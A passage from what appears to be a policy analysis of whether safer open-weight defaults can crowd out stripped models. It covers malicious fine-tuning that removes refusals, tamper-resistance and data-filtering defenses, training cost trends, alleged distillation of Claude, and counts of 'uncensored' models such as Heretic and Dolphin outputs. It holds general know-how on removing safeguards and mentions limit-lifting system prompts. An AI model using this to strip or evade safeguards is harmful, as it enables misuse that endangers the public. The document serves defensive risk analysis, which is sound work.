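An attacker with money can also train an open-weight model to be better at the harmful task. OpenAI tried this on the larger of its two gpt-oss models before it released them. It assumed an attacker who had technical skill, could collect specialist data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

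OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. OpenAI then trained it on biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology training worked fairly well. On a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat OpenAI's estimated human expert score of about 20 percent. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model.

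The hacking training achieved little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Without hints, no version completed any of the simulated network attacks.

A newer, more capable model such as Kimi K3 would give the same attacker a much better starting point. In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a maliciously retrained version before release.

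### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

Developers have tried to train models to keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. Hossain and colleagues attacked five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened and published. They also hardened three models themselves, using seven published defenses. No defense withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR, one of the better defenses, lowered the worst harmfulness rating by 0.12. But the hardened model's score on the ability test had fallen from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack, partly because the model no longer followed the required answer format.

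Some defenses helped against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned it, a defense named Booster cut the harmfulness rating of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That might be enough to keep a startup from accidentally weakening its model's safeguards, but it would not stop someone who set out to remove them.

Tests of such defenses often count how many training steps it takes to break them. Each step runs a batch of text through the model and adjusts its weights once. Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that when other teams ran the tests, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps. In his talk, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

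### How is missing knowledge different?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to change the model's behavior. If the developer filtered a subject out of the training data, the attacker has to teach the model that subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to identify which were harmless enough to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

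The researchers tested the models with questions on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism, as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on these questions, and no better than chance on one form of the test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than ten times what the best defenses added after the original training could withstand. Further training on harmless text did not give them this knowledge either. This is useful in a default model, because startups could adapt it to their own data without undoing the safeguard.

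OpenAI had less success. It filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology, possibly because half a dataset still teaches a model a good deal. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and report that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics.

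*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. The researchers consider strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but they estimate that one full training run on the missing data would cost an attacker only about $50.

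Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. They trained models on filtered data while also training them to do badly on the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless example. To make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the models somewhat worse on material the developer wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved with model size. The result is promising, though the leading free models are much larger than the one tested here.

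### What can filtering not cover?

A filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no defense they tried stopped an attack that combined retraining the model with giving it such text.

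O'Brien and colleagues expect the extra help to be limited in such cases, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. That seems fair for an expert, but a novice may not know which papers matter or how to turn them into a plan, and a model that is good at general reasoning might help with both. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may be worse at searching it, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

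Filtering also does little to reduce a model's general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

Hacking is an especially difficult case because the skills a coding assistant needs, such as reading a program, finding the mistake and writing working code, are much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a small effect. Fraud requires even less special knowledge, since a model that can write a good business letter can write a dishonest one. For both hacking and fraud, a safe default would still depend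 mostly on refusals.

### What would hold an amateur, and what would hold an expert?

A motivated amateur only has to download a copy of the model from which someone else has removed the safeguards. A safeguard therefore stops amateurs only if it also stops the most skilled person willing to publish such a copy, and trained refusals fall far short of that standard.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has a better chance of lasting than training a model to refuse. People remove refusals for many reasons unrelated to attacks, so many people are willing to do it. Far fewer would want to collect material on biological weapons, train a model on it and publish the result. Sites such as Hugging Face would also find it easier to restrict a model trained specifically for harm than one that merely doesn't refuse.

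But filtering the default would not be enough if an equally good free model already contained the knowledge. OpenAI's results suggest that at least some older open-weight models contain a fair amount of biological knowledge. For filtering to work, the default would have to become so much better than these models at everything else that going back to one would mean giving up a lot of capability. Amateurs would also have to be unable to supply the missing knowledge with documents from elsewhere.

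Retraining is cheap enough for an expert to pay for. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost $170 at the protein study's assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. If the 20-fold improvement in *DETER* carried over, the cost would rise to $3,400. Training a model 100 times larger on the same text would cost roughly 100 times as much, or $340,000, still within the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. This is a rough calculation, and larger models might relearn a subject from less text, which would make the attack cheaper.

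Good training data may be harder to get. The biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a larger project that cost more than $200,000, including its test questions. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get a lot of expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the relatively harmless texts they used instead, though they did not know how much of it an attacker would need.

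That would probably stop an amateur working alone. A trained virologist could choose many of the papers without help. The safeguards would stop a virologist only if they made the data and computing for retraining the free model cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch, because otherwise retraining would still be cheaper.

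## Who can train a model of their own?

Of the six kinds of actor, only state programs and a few heavily funded startups can train a leading general-purpose model from scratch. The others have to start from a model that someone else paid for. They can train a free model further until it is good at something harmful, or they can distill a stronger one. Both methods cost far less than training from scratch, and neither requires the builder to keep the original model's safeguards.

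### What a training run takes

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. DeepSeek used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train V3.2-Exp, a free model from September 2025. That figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which a commenter cites under the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, the run takes 2.6 million chip-hours, or about 110 days on 1,000 chips. At $5 per chip-hour, the price that the protein-model researchers assumed, it costs about $13 million. That excludes failed experiments, salaries and data, and a newer model such as Kimi K3 probably cost more.

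Companies at this level have far more than $13 million. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But money doesn't guarantee enough chips. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and by February was asking for help with a shortage of computing power, according to Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Good data is expensive too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending in the billions.

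The builder also needs people who can keep thousands of chips running together and know which methods work. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that leading developers had largely stopped publishing those methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

Hobbyists and lone attackers lack the money, specialists and chips to train a model. A large criminal group might have the money, but it would have to recruit specialists who can earn a great deal legally, then rent a thousand chips for months without making the supplier suspicious. A terrorist group would face the same problems, usually with less money. Most startups could not afford to train a model either, and build on other companies' models.

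Narrow scientific models are an exception. Pilz and colleagues write that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ operations to train. On the assumptions above, that is about 70 hours on one chip, or $350. They worry that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Such a tool would be of little use to someone who couldn't do the laboratory work, so it mostly helps experts.

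The cost of further training falls between these extremes, ranging from under $200 for removing refusals to the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss test. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds it reassuring that people who download an open model can use it but not improve it. He seems to be right about general ability, but the biology gains in OpenAI's test suggest that a well-funded attacker can improve a model in one subject.

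### The access effect and the performance effect

All of these costs are for one moment, and training gets cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues described the process with a simple formula. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price and speed of chips. A second function, *f*ₐ, describes how well the developer's methods turn those operations into performance, *p*:

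p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. This helps every developer, including the richest. A large developer therefore reaches a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual may eventually reach it too. By then the large developer has moved on to newer capabilities. The leaders have also kept raising their budgets, which widens the gap.

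The performance effect helps the crowding-out strategy with ordinary users, because no small builder's model will match the default. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack. Once a cheap model is that good, the attacker loses little by ignoring the default, even though the default is far better at everything else.

Pilz and colleagues hoped that leaders could use their better models for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They were less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped design.

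### How fast does training get cheaper?

Estimates of the yearly gain differ by more than a factor of ten. In 2024, Anson Ho and others found that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability had fallen by about two-thirds each year. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that capability *C* grows with the logarithm of training computation *F*:

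C = k·log F + b

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computing, and *b* rises as methods improve. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, while *k* averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. A year of better methods therefore helped as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three generations gave such different values that the full range for this multiplier is 1 (no gain) to 50.

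Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, but a builder who only wants to catch up can use distillation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, included distilled models. For each of about a dozen capability levels, it measured how fast the smallest amount of computing anyone had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold.

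These results are uncertain, with gains at individual capability levels ranging from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. A commenter objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves, which makes progress look faster than it is. The same commenter still thought 3 was too low for catching up, and their forecast for one capability level works out to about 13. MIRI's post gives an overall guess of 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch's best guess is 10, with an interval from 2 to 50.

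Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, roughly the upper figure Pilz and colleagues cite for GPT-4. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches $1 million after log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years.

| Yearly gain (*r*) | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A criminal group might have $1 million, and a keen hobbyist might have $10,000. But the example leaves out a lot, including cheaper chips, which would shorten the wait. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which the computing available per dollar doubled about every two years. Adding that to the slowest rate cuts the wait from 4.2 years to 3.2.

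Other omissions make the table too optimistic for a small builder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods with an older design at different scales. In models trained with 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 8. When the results are extrapolated to training runs of about 10²² operations, the move to one new architecture alone reduces it by a factor of 352. Part of the measured yearly gain may therefore come from developers building larger models, which someone with a small budget can't do. Epoch cautions that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

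Epoch also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. The table leaves out the cost of that data, wages, and the cost of running the finished model, which has grown because newer models do long calculations before they answer. The faster rates also depend partly on stronger models that a builder can copy from.

If the faster estimates are right, governments can rely on chip controls only briefly. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that controls on computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough. For most attackers, though, the table will matter only if free models become much harder to misuse, because a copy with its safeguards removed now costs almost nothing and is better than anything they could train.

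### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can save most of the computing needed to train a model. Epoch cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it was distilled from and took 3 percent of the computing. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude and does not offer it in China.

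In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes much larger campaigns and names seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them:

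| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then turned the transcripts into training material for its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. SenseTime instead bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company.

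Not every exchange went into training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them. Zhipu used Claude partly to grade and clean data.

Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. It also reports from its own research that distillation helped a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning carried over. The distilled model's builder can add new refusals, as Z.ai did to some extent with GLM-5.2, but decides which requests the model will refuse.

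Safeguards did obstruct one campaign. Zhipu tried to get hacking ability from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when Fable's protections spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less protected. Safeguards on a hosted model can therefore keep a rival from getting a skill from it, but only until the rival finds a less protected source of the same skill.

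The accused companies have said little. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that CNN had asked the three companies for comment in February and that DeepSeek had not publicly answered similar claims from OpenAI. Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about an earlier accusation Anthropic made in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a standard technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) includes no reply from the companies to the September report.

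China's Commerce Ministry responded to the earlier American claim that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the ministry says that the accusations lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

Anthropic competes with these companies and favors the export controls that keep advanced chips from them, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Even if its counts are accurate, they don't show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude. But the detail Anthropic gives about accounts and methods makes it very likely that something of the kind took place.

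Anthropic argues that copying a leading model on this scale requires advanced chips, so a small group would struggle to do it. But the group doesn't have to, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models. Whatever these companies learn from Claude can therefore reach anyone who downloads a copy with the safeguards removed.

### Does the lag give defenders time?

In his 2026 post, Alexander estimates that the best hosted models are about six months ahead of free ones, and he expects that lead to last. He takes some comfort from this delay, because if the hosted models are safe and the free ones turn out to be dangerous, the hosted models have those six months to warn people and prepare defenses. His argument is about AI systems seizing control, and he treats human misuse separately.

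Epoch AI found a shorter lag than the six months Alexander assumed. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index, which combines many tests. The difference in ability was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

Other measurements fit his claim better. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's figure by that factor would give seven or eight months. The paper's data are imperfect, partly because some companies that host open models run them badly, which could exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of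 furniture assembly, and UK AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months. A lag of six months is still plausible, but planning for four would be safer.

Four months may be enough to find and fix flaws in widely used software, if the developer of the hosted model recognizes the danger at once and warns others. But many organizations install fixes slowly, and no one could develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in that time. The lag also delays each new capability only once, because anyone can keep the weights after they are released.

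Alexander expects governments to react strongly after the first serious attacks using AI. He thinks early attacks will be small, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The main weakness of this argument, which he acknowledges, is that attempts are so rare and progress so fast that AI might pass from one stage to the other before anybody tries. A ban after the first attack would also come too late for models already on people's computers, though it could prevent the release of better ones.

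The crowding-out strategy would shorten this time, because each open-weight default good enough to win users also brings free models closer to the best hosted ones.

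## What do hobbyists and startups use?

Hobbyists and startups have a lot to gain from a better free model, and few want to harm anyone, so the crowding-out strategy should work on them if it works on anybody. Most seem to use popular models. Some switch to models stripped of their safeguards, often for reasons unrelated to crime, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many.

### How many leave the default?

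Most people never handle a model's weights. Orr (2026) writes in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that the vast majority use closed models through official apps. The claim is believable because Orr co-founded Alice, a security company that has more to gain from making models stripped of their safeguards look common.

Some of the best evidence on people who run free models themselves comes from a scan by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. They looked for computers whose owners had opened the program Ollama to the whole internet, which requires changing only one setting. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scan found 175,108 of these computers in 130 countries over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, while about 23,000 stayed reachable and produced most of the recorded activity.

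The owners had mostly chosen the same few models. Meta's Llama came first, Alibaba's Qwen2 second and Google's Gemma 2 third, whether the researchers counted machines, sightings or days online. The models were usually small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters. Owners seem to be picking default models, but the ranking doesn't show how many kept the refusals, because a Llama with its refusals removed still counts as a Llama.

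The scan gives only indirect evidence of how common stripped models are. At least 201 machines, about 0.1 percent of the total, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to ignore its usual limits. SentinelOne calls this count a lower bound because many prompts were hidden. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read the prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. Neither figure is the share of stripped models, because people can give an "uncensored" prompt to an ordinary model or run a stripped model without one.

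Download counts don't settle the question either. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) gives a newer figure than Sokhansanj's total of 43 million. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that automatically strips models of their guardrails, said in May that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads. 10a Labs found only about 1,500 original stripped models, made by any method, in the four and a half months after Heretic appeared. Weidmann's total may be higher because the number of models grew quickly after 10a Labs' count ended in early March, or because his total includes repackaged copies.

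Comparing such totals with all downloads of free models would give an unreliable number. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, explains that automated systems and repeated requests inflate download counts, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and then serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download. Most stripped models are small, while a startup's main model may be large, so these errors probably don't cancel out. Researchers also disagree about which models to count as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, its most downloaded entry with more than 19 million downloads, because the model never had safeguards to strip.

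*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download history, which leaves out duplicates and is more precise than the public counts. Someone with that data could at least compare stripped and ordinary models on the same terms. The data still wouldn't show how often people use a model after downloading it.

### Why do they leave?

Some people are tired of refusals. WXXI News reports that users of the big chatbots complain when the chatbots refuse harmless requests. Others want privacy, since a model on their own computer works without an internet connection and its developer can't see what they ask. A safe open-weight model would give them that privacy just as well as one with its safeguards removed.

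Sexual material is harder to accommodate. Several people on X said they used stripped models to generate pornography, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that erotic role-play was a leading use of uncensored models. A developer could keep some of these users by allowing sexual or violent fiction about invented adults, but its models should still refuse other requests. The European nonprofit AI Forensics put an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing any images. It received 1,081 submissions in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The tool was not labeled as being for adult content, but 73 percent of the submissions were sexual, and most of those asked it to undress the person in a photograph. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Some ordinary users therefore make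 harmful requests, and no safe default could satisfy everyone in this group.

Security work gives people a better reason to leave a default model. When closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation in July, the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) recounts. GLM-5.2 is also popular, so people can leave one default without using a copy stripped of its safeguards. But some defensive work does require a model that won't refuse. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack.

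Weidmann objects on principle. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". A safer or more capable model from one of those companies would not resolve his objection.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In 2022, hobbyists rejected a safer version of a free image model. The British company Stability AI released the original model, Stable Diffusion, in August. It makes pictures from written descriptions. People could run it at home, and they quickly began adapting it to particular styles and subjects. In November the company released version 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of its training data.

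Many users were angry. The new version was bad at nudity, as intended, but they also found it worse at drawing people and imitating named artists. The filter had removed many innocent pictures of people along with the sexual ones. The new version was worse at imitating artists because Stability AI had also replaced the part of the system that interprets the written description, and the new part recognized fewer names.

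In December Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. But many hobbyists stayed with version 1.5, which they already had and others kept making add-ons for. The company won more of them over in 2023 with SDXL, a clearly more capable model.

Nobody knows how many people rejected version 2.0 because of the filter and how many because its pictures disappointed them. The episode still supports Seger and colleagues' warning that users may not adopt a safer version, and it extends that warning to people with no malicious purpose. Since users could keep the old model for free, a developer who wants them to replace it has to offer one that is better for the things they do with it.

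### What do people build on stripped models?

10a Labs published the fullest count of stripped models in September 2026. It searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and kept 12,360 of them:

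| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed, repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Mixtures of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

At least 1,055 accounts made stripped models, and 61 percent of them made only one. The release of Heretic in late 2025 increased the number of original stripped models published each month from about 89 to about 338.

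Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 percent of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, produced 36 percent and takes requests from the public. Another, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6 percent of them stripped of safeguards. Its owner seems to convert whatever is available, with no special interest in removing safeguards.

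10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37 percent. Security tools and programs for processing documents each made up 16 percent, and 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories. The study classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either honest or harmful purposes.

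These figures have serious limits. One language model did the classifying in a single pass, and no person checked a sample, so the error rate is unknown. The malicious class is broad enough to include hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, and careful readers might well disagree about what belongs in it. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the study probably missed many applications in Chinese and other Asian languages. It also covered only public code, and startups usually keep theirs private.

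Most of the applications probably have few users. GitHub users can give stars to projects they like, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. The 25 percent is a share of published projects, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the people who use stripped models are criminals.

### A second default

The builders of these applications did not search widely for a model. One family of stripped models, Dolphin, powers 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's presence in Ollama's catalog of models, which lets a builder install it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 percent.

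The timing also suggests that easy access matters more than the number of models on offer. Builders published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began as Ollama's catalog matured, before the surge in models. But interest in AI applications of every kind was growing then, and the study has no comparison group of ordinary applications. Application counts also don't measure popularity. Models from a maker called huihui-ai power only 109 applications, but those have 4,264 stars, the most of any group whose model the study could identify.

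Even so, many people who leave the main default evidently switch to another one. They want a model that doesn't refuse, and they use whichever is easiest to install.

Some startups now sell that convenience. Venice.ai offers 144 models through one service, including mainstream models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and openly uncensored ones. It paid Dolphin's creator to modify a Mistral model, and the modified version reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies of that version. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either this model or Venice's service, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, so price is hardly an obstacle.

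Abliteration AI began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusal behavior removed in September, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company runs the model on its own machines and doesn't offer the altered weights for download. A service like this lets paying customers use a stripped model that is too large for most home computers, but the company can still log requests and close accounts, either by choice or because a government requires it.

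Startups that build products on uncensored models are fairly easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined 188 web applications from seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 used such models. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to estimate the share among startups in general. Unlike an accounting startup, a company selling sexual role-play has a commercial reason to use a model that doesn't refuse requests.

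### Could registries and repackagers hold people back?

If most people who leave take whichever model is easiest to install, the companies that run the catalogs could change which model that is. Ollama could stop offering Dolphin as a one-command install. Hugging Face could act against the three accounts that make half of the repackaged copies, which would affect far more of the supply than pursuing a thousand separate makers.

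10a Labs identifies repackaging as the narrowest point in the supply, but also gives reasons to expect less from takedowns. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile or models of Triangle104, an account that had published 936 repackaged copies, but other accounts' versions remain available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the uncensored models it identified had spread to five other platforms. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available even if sites remove stripped models.

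An earlier purge of image models had mixed results. Civitai, a site for sharing them, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after it changed its rules in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found copies of deleted models on Hugging Face. If the headline figure is about right, roughly a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there, and others may have reappeared elsewhere. But the purge probably made most of them harder to find, which matters because so many users choose whatever is convenient.

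Hugging Face's penalties include removing content and closing accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the company's rules. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to create child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Much of the enforcement depends on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users can report a repository with a button that opens a public discussion. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the company intervened against uncensored models only after such reports.

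*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how hacking models test Hugging Face's rules. The policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for any of these purposes, and in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In early October, Hugging Face took down Audnai's version of GLM-5.3, which had its refusals removed and a name ending in "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November the site still hosted another of Audnai's versions without refusals, under the same name minus "for offensive cyber". Users have to accept conditions before downloading it.

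Hugging Face can't have judged by the name alone, because it left up other models with similar advertising. One version of GLM-5.3 is advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claim that it produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. GitHub at least tells developers in its published rules that it will consider how a project is configured, described and marketed, as well as the sites it links to. But any rule that relies on makers' descriptions gives them a reason to write blander ones.

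Audnai was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 11, a week after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the free model that came closest to a safe default, and the unrestricted version was apparently available on the same site almost as soon as the original.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. But he thinks giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different, and that someone should raise the matter with Hugging Face. He seems right, because even if a registry can't keep skilled people from getting these models, it can stop recommending them to everyone else.

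Stricter rules would also burden honest people. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* quotes Irene Solaiman, who directs public policy at Hugging Face, as calling the site "necessarily permissive" toward contributors. After this year's attacks on several AI platforms, some sites might let only verified members publish models. She worries that open-source AI would then become less open just as it has won public support, and independent researchers and amateurs would find it harder to take part. A narrower change, such as leaving stripped models out of search results and one-command catalogs, would burden them less.

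### Accidents among well-meaning users

Accidents are the danger for which ordinary users matter most. They are hard to count when people run models at home, because no provider sees what went wrong. The recorded cases from 2025 and 2026 include problems that a model could not have prevented by refusing a request.

Many owners of the open Ollama machines probably never meant to let strangers in. An intruder can use such a machine to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the machines advertised that their models could use tools, for instance to run code or reach other systems, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text. SentinelOne considers this combination of open access and tool use the most serious risk it found.

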